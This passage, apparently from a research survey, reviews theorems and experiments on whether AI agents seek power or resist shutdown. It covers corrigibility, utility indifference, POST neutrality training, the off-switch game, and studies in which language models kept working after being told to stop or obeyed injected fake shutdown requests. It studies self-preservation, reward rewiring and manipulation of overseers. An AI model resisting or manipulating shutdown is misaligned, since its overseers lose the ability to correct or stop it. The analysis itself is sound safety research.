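If the agent can keep returning to n states, the figure is n/(n + 1), provided the discount rate is high enough that repeated visits to any of them outweigh a single visit.

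The actual imbalance in this model is much greater than the theorem guarantees. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is best only one time in 4,000, because Off's reward has to be more than ten times that of every job. If Off gave its reward at every step, as it does in Turner and colleagues' model, shutting down would be best one time in four, so nearly all of the difference comes from a convention about how to value being off.

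### The albino snake

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, including the random choice of goal, and ask for research into how likely those assumptions are to hold. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the random choice is implausible. He asks you to imagine finding someone's unattended pet albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. You have never been in this situation, but you have learned from experience that stealing is wrong, and that lesson applies here too, so you will almost certainly walk away. As in his example of the old lady, adding more bad options hardly changes how likely you are to do so.

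Under the equal-likelihood premise, training teaches an agent nothing about states it has not visited. An agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes could still be as likely as not to steal an albino one. Thorstad replies that modern systems learn to recognise general features such as theft and apply them to new cases. He agrees that these systems may get too little practice with shutdown requests and that more practice could make them safer, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

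The theorem still gives a weaker guarantee when the goals are not equally likely. If training is at most k times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as any one of its swapped versions, then with n jobs available the probability of avoiding shutdown is at least n/(n + k). A hundredfold bias towards accepting shutdown cuts the guarantee from 75% to about 3% when there are three jobs, but leaves it at 99% when there are 10,000. A defender could therefore argue that the real world offers too many alternatives to shutdown for any ordinary bias to outweigh them. The snake example is a good answer to this. Someone who has learned not to steal rejects a whole class of options at once, so their bias towards walking away grows with the number of options in the class.

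CoinRun is also evidence against the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. The formal definition of these goals puts no limits on rewards in unseen levels, so an agent with a randomly drawn goal would head for arbitrary places in them. The real agent instead ran competently to the end of the level. Training had shaped its behaviour in new situations, but the agent had learned to pursue the end of the level rather than the coin. Thorstad is therefore right about the assumption, but agents that generalize from features can still go wrong.

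An experiment that Thorstad discusses also gives mixed evidence. Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen AI models to solve a series of maths problems, and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. If these models had random goals for unfamiliar situations, the instruction would be one more unfamiliar detail and should make little difference, yet it made a large difference to o3 and GPT-5. But Grok 4 still resisted in most runs, so compliance could not have been taken for granted.

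### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks what she would probably do if she were perfectly rational, leaving training out of the analysis.

Gallow represents Sia's desires with a numerical score for each complete way the world could turn out. Every world's score has the same average, is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and is independent of the other worlds' scores. The description of a world includes what Sia does, so she can care about her own actions as well as their results.

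Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. For example, she is as likely to prefer calculating more digits of π as she is to prefer stopping to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when she has more than two options or faces a sequence of choices.

Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several worlds, and averages vary less than the values of single worlds, so a sure thing is more often the best act (and more often the worst). Gallow measures certainty as the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible worlds, which is 1 for a sure thing and about 0.71 for a coin toss. The bias can be slight. In his example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹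 chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

Sia also tends to keep her present desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that will make her choose a. Keeping them is better unless changing them and getting a scores higher than both other outcomes. If all three scores come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow doesn't claim that this holds in every decision, but he considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even this item, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

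The last bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others on later days, she waits four times out of five, much like the driver in the street with five parking bays. Gallow shows that this bias can lead her to risk death, even though it can look like a drive to survive. Suppose she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many plans begin with playing and only one with the safe option.

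Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

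Gallow's result depends heavily on the scores being independent. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds almost equally if they differ by one paperclip, and it won't care about most other details. Gallow's sampling almost never produces such an agent. Typical desires in his model value every detail of history separately, even trivial ones. He has good reason to choose this model, since Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without knowing what the agent desires. But a defender of that argument can give up this generality and argue from the simpler goals that people might actually give a machine.

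### When more power is always better

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the agent's goals and finds more support for instrumental convergence. His agents maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Their goals are random, and swapping the values of any two outcomes doesn't change how likely a goal is. Tarsney also assumes that no agent is indifferent to everything and that every other goal has some chance of occurring. He doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

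He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions. Convergence towards a kind of position is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strict if more likely, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each relation must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

Power, for Tarsney, is a matter of which lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. He compares positions in four ways:

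| What position A offers compared with B | Strength of convergence towards A |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| Room to improve on B's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| Room to improve in every direction on a relabelled copy of B's lotteries | Strict |

As an example of the first row, suppose A offers tea or coffee and B offers only tea. Half of all random agents prefer coffee and choose A. The others are indifferent between A and B and pick at random, so A is chosen three times in four. The second row is closer to the case of money or computing power, which help with almost any aim. An agent in that situation will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get from B to A.

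Tarsney thinks survival usually belongs in the first two rows. A living agent can always do nothing, so with some idealization it can bring about everything that would have happened if it had died. Gallow finds no bias toward survival because his worlds include the agent's choices. Surviving and doing nothing is then a different world from dying, and Sia might prefer either. They disagree about whether an agent's goals concern only what happens or also how it comes about, and neither paper's mathematics shows which is true of future AI systems.

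Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets you rule out any one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. The other lets you raise one outcome's chance to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent who hates one outcome and likes the others equally is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first position, but has an 11/12 chance in the second. An agent who likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/4 chance in the second. We need to know which kind of agent is more common before we can rank the two positions by power in a way that predicts behaviour.

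Real choices usually involve trade-offs of this kind, so Tarsney expects his positive results to be of limited use in predicting behaviour. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. If future AI systems have a real chance of getting it, most of them will be inclined to seek it, unless their prospects are already very good without it or the downsides of seeking it are too great. If they live among many strong rivals, as powerful people do today, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they do.

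Power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. For example, if each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. He also does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, so Gallow's even odds are not very reassuring.

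### What each paper exchanges

The four papers each do without a premise that an earlier argument relied on, but each then needs another to reach real systems:

| Paper | Premise it removes | Premise it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli | Agents act optimally | Training can redirect agents between final outcomes, and the setting people use is a typical one |
| Krakovna and Kramar | The agent's goal is the reward it was trained on | Training picks at random among the goals that fit its data |
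| Gallow | Goals are rewards attached to the states of an MDP | The agent is ideally rational, and its desires about different worlds are independent |
| Tarsney | Desires about different outcomes are independent | The agent's options differ clearly in power, as when near-absolute power is within reach |

All four still treat goals as a random draw in some sense. Thorstad takes the lesson to be "nothing from nothing", meaning that we can't predict dangerous power-seeking without substantial assumptions about what agents want and how they came to want it. Krakovna and Kramar do make such an assumption. It is probably false, but it is the easiest of the four to test because it concerns what training does. Gallow and Tarsney use randomness to represent our ignorance, and no experiment on a trained system could show that they were wrong to do so.

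Clark (2026) cites the power-seeking theorems in *The Veto Variable*, which argues that an agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken people's ability to override it. Clark notes that "tends to" in Turner and Tadepalli's title describes shuffled objectives, not any particular agent, and that Krakovna and Kramar replace one idealization with another. The summary that follows makes a bolder claim, that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. It includes learned goals among the examples, although Krakovna and Kramar's proof involves no trained system. Clark then leaves open whether today's most advanced models represent shutdown as a cost. The paper's main argument, that an agent whose goal takes time will do worse if someone may stop it early, doesn't depend on the theorems. In reply to Gallow, Clark concedes that knowing the direction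 of this effect without its size establishes an incentive but isn't enough to predict behavior.

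## Proofs that capable agents will resist or seek shutdown

The power-seeking theorems give the agent an Off state but leave out anyone who might want to put it there. Another line of work starts with that person. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They list four things such a system must do at a minimum:

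- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they are broken.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

"Corrigibility" treats failure to produce corrigible agents as reason enough to give up on a project. Nobody knew how to write all four of its requirements for such agents as mathematics, so the paper studies a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The button is a toy model meant to make the difficulties easier to see, not a device intended for real AI systems.

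### How much should being off be worth?

In their model, an agent that maximizes expected utility acts once, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers supply one utility function for ordinary work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. The simplest way to combine them is to use the shutdown function if somebody presses the button and the work function otherwise. The programmers then have to decide how much shutting down is worth compared with working.

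Suppose a day's work is worth 10 to our warehouse robot, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its button. By spending effort that costs it 1 unit of work, the robot can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utilities are:

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
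| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Soares and colleagues prove that both failures are general. An agent that values shutdown too little will give something up to keep its button from being pressed, and one that values shutdown too much will give something up to get it pressed. The second failure can also be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something terrible so that its programmers press it.

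The middle row works because being off is worth exactly as much as working. But that balance won't last, because the value of working changes with events. Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference restores the balance automatically by adding a correction to the agent's utility whenever somebody presses the button:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here, a is the agent's first action, U_N is the utility function for work, and U_S is the utility function for shutting down. With the correction, the expected utility of any first action equals E[U_N | not pressed; a], whether or not a press follows. The agent therefore won't give up even the smallest amount of work just to change the chance of a press.

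The agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it could, with slightly more effort, make the machinery halt when the agent is shut down. That effort lowers the value of its work, and the correction cancels any benefit if someone presses the button. So the agent won't add this feature, no matter how dangerous the machinery is. Carey and Everitt (2023) account for this problem in *Human Control*, where their model counts the system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too.

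The agent can also exploit the formula's "not pressed" condition. In Soares and colleagues' example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a tiny arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

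Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about fixing the machinery problem, because an agent can't act exactly as if the button didn't exist while also spending effort to keep it working. They also rejected adding penalties for manipulation, since an agent that still wanted to manipulate people would search for methods the penalties didn't cover. Their theorems rule out several designs but don't show that every design must fail.

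### Thornley's smaller problem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets fewer requirements. His agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. It need not repair the button, accept other modifications or build obedient successors. His theorems also cover more agents, because he doesn't assume that they maximize expected utility.

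In the setting for his first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. We can reuse the chances of 50%, 10% and 90%. The agent's choice affects only these chances, so trying to prevent a press uses up no time or energy. Each choice gives the agent a lottery over trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. Thornley then makes six assumptions:

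- Option Set Independence: whether the agent prefers one lottery to another doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to get or choose next.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care whether it tried to interfere with the button, as long as everything else is the same.
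- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between things the agent values equally makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

Suppose the robot would rather keep running than be off. The proof goes roughly like this:

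1. The robot doesn't care about the attempt itself, so being off is equally good whichever of the three actions came before. The same is true of still running.
2. By Transitivity, the robot therefore prefers running to being off after all three actions.
3. Looking one step ahead, it treats preventing as a 90% chance of running, leaving the button alone as a 50% chance, and causing a press as a 10% chance.
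4. By Better Chances, it prefers the 90% chance, so it tries to prevent a press.

If the robot prefers to be off, the same steps show that it will try to get the button pressed. Each assumption sounds mild, but together they imply that a robot with any preference about the result will interfere with the button. The remaining step is to show that useful agents have such a preference.

Thornley's next theorem helps with this by assuming Completeness. A complete agent can compare any two options, so if it prefers neither, it must value them equally, and any improvement to one will make the agent prefer that one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, with 0 to 5 discoveries, and for runs of the same length it prefers more discoveries to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 discoveries and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with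 3 to either. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 are ties, and in at least 30 the agent prefers one run to the other.

His last theorem no longer assumes that the agent can interfere with the button without giving anything up. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and that an extra idle step before shutdown makes no difference to it. Then it will give up the 50 facts if this prevents an immediate shutdown and lets it find the 101. A more patient agent will give up more. Agents generally need patience and detailed preferences to be useful, and Thornley's theorems connect both to interference with the button.

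### Could training make the agent leave the button alone?

Thornley uses the conditions of his theorems as a checklist, because an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of them. The obvious one to violate is the agent's indifference to its own attempts to tamper with the button. Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering by giving it less reward whenever it blocks someone's way to the button.

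Thornley doubted that training an agent to be averse to interfering with shutdown would provide real assurance. An agent can interfere in many ways, including by misleading people, and there is no simple rule for what counts as interference. Training might produce a general aversion, or only aversions to the particular methods that the developers thought to punish. Thornley argued that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell which had happened. The aversion might also be too weak, holding throughout training but giving way when the agent found an opportunity much larger than any it had met before.

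These doubts are about what developers can verify, and the theorems add only that a patient agent may be willing to give up a lot to get around an aversion. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. His albino snake example also applies here, since a model that has learned a general concept of theft might learn a general concept of tampering. That makes success more likely than Thornley's discussion suggests, but it does not provide the assurance Thornley was asking for.

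### A result about agents that can rewrite their reward

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a broader negative result. It starts from the five criteria that Soares and colleagues set for the button problem. These cover the same requirements as Thornley's three and add that any successors the agent builds must also obey the button.

Nayebi's model is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. One action turns the agent off, after which it receives a reward of 0 forever. Another rewires the agent's reward, replacing every later reward with a fixed number more than twice the highest genuine one. The reward function also mistakenly scores some catastrophic states above zero. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can get an agent that maximizes total reward to meet all five criteria across environments of this kind.

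The proof compares the total discounted reward from each option. If the highest genuine reward is 1 and the discount rate is 0.9, working without rewiring yields at most 10, rewiring the reward to 2.1 yields 21, and being off yields 0. So the agent rewires its reward whenever it can. Nayebi then adds a very rewarding state that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, and the best policy goes through it.

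Most of the result depends on the rewiring action. Without it, a designer could at least penalize working after someone presses the button so heavily that the agent would prefer a reward of 0. An agent that can rewrite its reward escapes the penalty. But this assumes that the agent values whatever number its reward channel delivers after the change. An agent that wanted packed boxes could foresee that rewiring itself would leave the boxes unpacked. Turner's warning that trained agents need not pursue reward therefore weakens the link between this theorem and real systems. If nobody has pressed the button, the agent's reluctance to take the off action is also weak evidence of resistance, because Soares and colleagues didn't want agents to shut themselves down unprompted.

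Nayebi's solution is to score the agent separately on five things, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. He weights the scores so that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer. He then analyzes a one-round version of the off-switch game, in which an assistant can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. He proves that the best assistant always waits, because waiting earns +1 for deference and the alternatives earn −1.

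The weighted scores still add up to a single number, and the one-round game has no rewiring action, so this proof avoids the main obstacle in the negative result without overcoming it. The guarantee for many rounds also requires a discount rate below 1/3 at best, unless designers limit the size of the rewards. At 1/3, a reward four steps away counts for about 1% of its value. An agent that impatient could hardly plan, which is the trade-off between patience and safety that Thornley described. Nayebi also shows that deference alone doesn't guarantee good results, because a perfectly corrigible assistant will carry out harmful actions if the person approves everything.

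### An agent that nobody has asked to stop

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's theorem is that it describes an agent deciding what to do about its shutdown button when nobody has asked it to shut down. He illustrates this with his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than drop it, but once Thorstad asks him to drop it, he would rather drop it, and he does. According to Thorstad, the theorem is about the kind of preference the dog has before being asked.

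Thorstad adds a first step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The agent takes this into account and then chooses among the same three actions. Thorstad thinks the request could change the agent's choice for two reasons.

One reason an agent might prefer to shut down is that the request is evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Suppose a robot values a day's work at 10, being off at 0 and a catastrophe at −2,000. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, carrying on is worth about 8. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 1 in 100, carrying on is worth about −10, and it would rather be off. This fits Thornley's theorem, which then implies that the robot will try to get its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad doesn't count that as a failure. He drops the requirement that agents never encourage their own shutdown, because an agent about to cause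 a catastrophe perhaps should.

The other reason is that the agent may value obedience for its own sake. An agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between a trajectory where it honours a request and one where it defies it. This violates the condition about attempted manipulation, so the theorem doesn't apply to that agent.

Both replies depend on the agent caring about the right things. If the robot values only boxes and gives a catastrophe a value of 0, carrying on is still worth 9.9 after the request, and it will try to prevent a press. Thorstad accepts this, but he thinks defenders of the shutdown argument have to show that agents will be this indifferent to human wishes. Thornley argues only that it may be hard to build agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fail to do so without being dangerous, and gives his dog as an example.

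I think Thorstad is right that the theorem can't establish this unconcern. But leaving out the request matters less than it first seems, because the worry also includes an agent that disables the switch before anyone has a reason to use it, when there is no request to learn from. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, who expects AI systems "to act preemptively to preserve their own existence". Thornley's model fits this version of the worry quite well, provided the agent has the preferences he describes. Thorstad's enriched model is better suited to his own question of whether an agent would ignore a clear warning that it was about to cause an existential catastrophe.

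### Making the agent want to be off

Some researchers accept that an agent with a preference about its off-button will act on that preference, and try to choose a safe one. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Such an AI will press its off-button if it gains access to it. People can get a weaker system to work by offering to shut it down in return. Soares and colleagues object that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

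Conitzer develops a version with two barriers. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a dangerous ability can break through it and find a shutdown button on the other side. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, if developers worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits.

He acknowledges several things that could go wrong. The AI might first build other systems to keep it off, or help similar AIs shut down, hoping they would do the same for it. People might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier until the safeguard was useless. If the AI failed to escape for years, society might come to depend on it before it found the button. Most of these problems arise outside the moment that Thornley's theorem describes, when the agent has just three options and its choice affects only the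 chance that the button is pressed.

### Having no preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes giving up Completeness. Thornley (2025) notes that small sets of simple conditions can have surprising consequences, and looks for a set that makes an agent safe to shut down. He settled on a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which allows the agent to prefer one trajectory to another only if both last equally long.

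The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long. But it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs that mix a short run with a long one. This is a gap in the agent's preferences, which small improvements to either run don't close. If the agent were merely indifferent, one more fact would make it prefer the improved run.

A forum version of *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* gives a two-step argument that an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs won't spend resources on resisting shutdown. First, lacking such preferences will "plausibly" keep the agent neutral about length, so that it doesn't spend resources on changing the chances of a longer or shorter run. Second, this neutrality would "plausibly" stop it spending resources on resisting shutdown. Both steps are bridge premises. The agent's preferences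 don't determine what it does when it has no preference, so researchers have to train for the behaviour and test it.

In the paper itself, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) do this with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent earns most by varying the length and doing its task well each time. They measure the result with two scores. Neutrality is highest when every available length is equally likely:

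Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the run has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. Usefulness compares the agent's performance at each length with the best possible performance at that length. In a simple game about collecting coins, the formula is:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (average coins collected in runs of length l) / (most coins possible in runs of length l)

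### Full marks and fewer coins

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor and will shut down after two moves. One step to its left is a coin. One step to its right is a button that delays shutdown, giving the robot five moves in total. Beyond the button are an empty square and then three coins in a row. If the robot goes left, it gets one coin, the most it can collect in two moves. If it goes right, it presses the button on its first move and collects the last of the three coins on its fifth.

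| What the robot does | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Goes left or right with equal probability | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The random robot gets full marks on both measures but collects a third fewer coins than the robot that always goes right. This loss doesn't affect Usefulness, which compares short runs only with other short runs. If there were 99 coins on the right, the random robot would average 50, and its Usefulness would still be 1. With two possible run lengths, it can lose at most about half of the coins, but with ten it could lose up to 90%.

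Thorstad, who uses a similar example, compares this to a bad argument against paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't. In both cases you'd be better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out the effect of paying on whether you go to jail, just as Usefulness leaves out the robot's effect on how long it runs. Thorstad calls the lost coins a "safety tax", and doubts that developers should accept it before they have better evidence that agents would resist shutdown.

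He notes that Cullen, Garland and colleagues, who trained more advanced agents in the same way for *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), recognize the gap. They accept that the average number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. In their defense, one can argue that the lost coins follow from the property they want. The robot loses coins only where it controls how long it runs, and its designers don't want it to care about that decision. If a person sets the length of every shift, a Neutral robot may do just as much work as any other. It would lose more if running out of battery counted as shutdown, since it would then have no reason to recharge.

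The corridor also shows how far Neutrality is from Thornley's original requirement. The random robot delays its own shutdown half the time and has no reason not to, because it gives up nothing by pressing the delay button. The safety argument is about an agent that would have to give something up to delay shutdown, and a high Neutrality score in a game without that trade-off doesn't test it.

Cullen and colleagues used language models to test the premise that the gridworld scores left open. They trained four models, then gave them unfamiliar problems in which a model could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. The forum version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that the trained models did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points less often in a follow-up where there was little to gain. This is direct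 evidence for the premise, although it comes from written answers and not from agents facing a real shutdown.

### What language models do when told to stop

Other experiments measure how existing models respond to shutdown. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 mostly kept resisting after it was instructed to comply. Thorstad reports that it still resisted 67% of the time when told more clearly to comply even if this interrupted its task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced the rate to 2%. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda told three leading models exactly how to comply, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation.

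In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cover far more situations. They inserted shutdown requests into records of tasks in progress and asked seven models to respond, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on fixing software bugs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those based on real conversations with developers. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

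The researchers also ran tests without any means of checking, and hid unauthorized shutdown requests in the data that models read during their tasks. The results for the command-line tasks were:

| Model | Failed to stop, could check the request | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped for an unauthorized request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
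| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 failed to stop in nearly a quarter of tests when it couldn't check the request, and in almost none when it could. Doubt about who was asking may explain much of the difference, though the tests that allowed checking also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could verify the request. The lowest refusal rate isn't necessarily the best, because Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed genuine requests but also stopped for most of the fake ones (last column).

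With these rates, there is now good evidence for the fairly modest claim that some current models will sometimes carry on with an ordinary task after someone tells them to stop. The evidence no longer comes from one task or mostly from one model, which was Thorstad's complaint about the earlier study. The claim concerns Thornley's requirement that an agent shut down when told to. His first theorem is about the separate requirement that the agent leave the button alone beforehand, which Biyani and colleagues didn't test, because their models had no chance to interfere with a request before it arrived. Carrying on also would not have caused a catastrophe in any of these experiments, so the rates are little help in answering Thorstad's question of whether an agent would ignore a warning that it was about to cause one.

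## The off-switch game and its reassuring answer

Thornley's theorems are about agents that already know what they want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants but isn't sure what that is. They reached the much more hopeful conclusion that if the person is rational, the robot never does better by keeping her from switching it off.

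Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper had two origins. He and his colleagues wanted to extend Soares and colleagues' work on corrigibility to a model that includes a person. His adviser, Stuart Russell, also kept hearing from AI researchers about turning machines off and felt they were missing a fairly obvious point about incentives.

### Asking first

Suppose our warehouse robot plans to clear out an aisle, but doesn't know whether the operator wants to keep the boxes. It moves first and has three choices:

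- It can clear the aisle at once. This stands for anything that bypasses the operator, such as disabling the off switch.
- It can announce the plan and wait. The operator then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off.

Call the value of clearing the aisle U, measured by how good it is for the operator, and let switching off be worth 0. The operator knows U. The robot has only probabilities for it, but U is what it tries to maximize. A rational operator lets the robot go ahead when U is zero or more, and otherwise switches it off. The proof takes four steps:

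1. If the robot waits, the result is worth U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. In other words, it is worth the larger of U and 0.
2. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U, which is what acting at once would yield. It is also never less than 0, which is what switching off would yield.
3. This is true for every value of U, so it is true on average, whatever probabilities the robot has. In symbols, E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).
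4. If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. It beats acting at once when U is negative, and it beats switching off when U is positive.

Now suppose clearing the aisle is worth 10 if the boxes are junk, which has a probability of 0.6, and −8 if they aren't:

| Robot's choice | Boxes are junk (60%) | Boxes are wanted (40%) | Expected value |
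|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the aisle at once | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 10 | 0 | **6** |

Asking is worth 3.2 more than acting, which is the expected harm the operator prevents (0.4 × 8). A robot that was 99% sure the boxes were junk would still ask, but it would gain only 0.08.

The operator's decision has to depend on U for this to work. If a power cut stopped the robot half the time, whatever was in the boxes, waiting would be worth only 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to explain why Soares and colleagues could at best make their agent indifferent to its button. That agent has nothing to learn from a press, whereas this robot treats one as evidence that its plan was bad. (Thorstad's reply to Thornley, that a shutdown request is a warning, relies on the same idea.)

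### An operator who makes mistakes

Suppose the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e. When the boxes are junk, she lets the robot go ahead with probability 1 − e, which adds 6(1 − e) to the expected value of asking. When they aren't, she wrongly lets it go ahead with probability e, which subtracts 3.2e. Asking is therefore worth 6 − 9.2e. This falls below 2.8 when e exceeds about 0.35, and the robot then clears the aisle without asking.

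For any plan that the robot expects to be good, the threshold is the expected harm divided by the sum of the expected harm and the expected benefit. Here that is 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. For the robot that is 99% sure, it is 0.08/9.98, or less than 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a robot with no doubt will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

Sometimes we would want the robot to behave this way. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also use a more forgiving model of human error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise:

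Pr(operator lets the robot go ahead) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The operator is almost perfect when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when β is very large. With β at 5, she wrongly stops the robot 12% of the time and wrongly lets it proceed 17% of the time. Asking is then worth about 4.7, so the robot asks. With β at 20, those error rates rise to 38% and 40%, and asking is worth only about 2.5, so the robot doesn't ask.

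If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to ask has a neat formula:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

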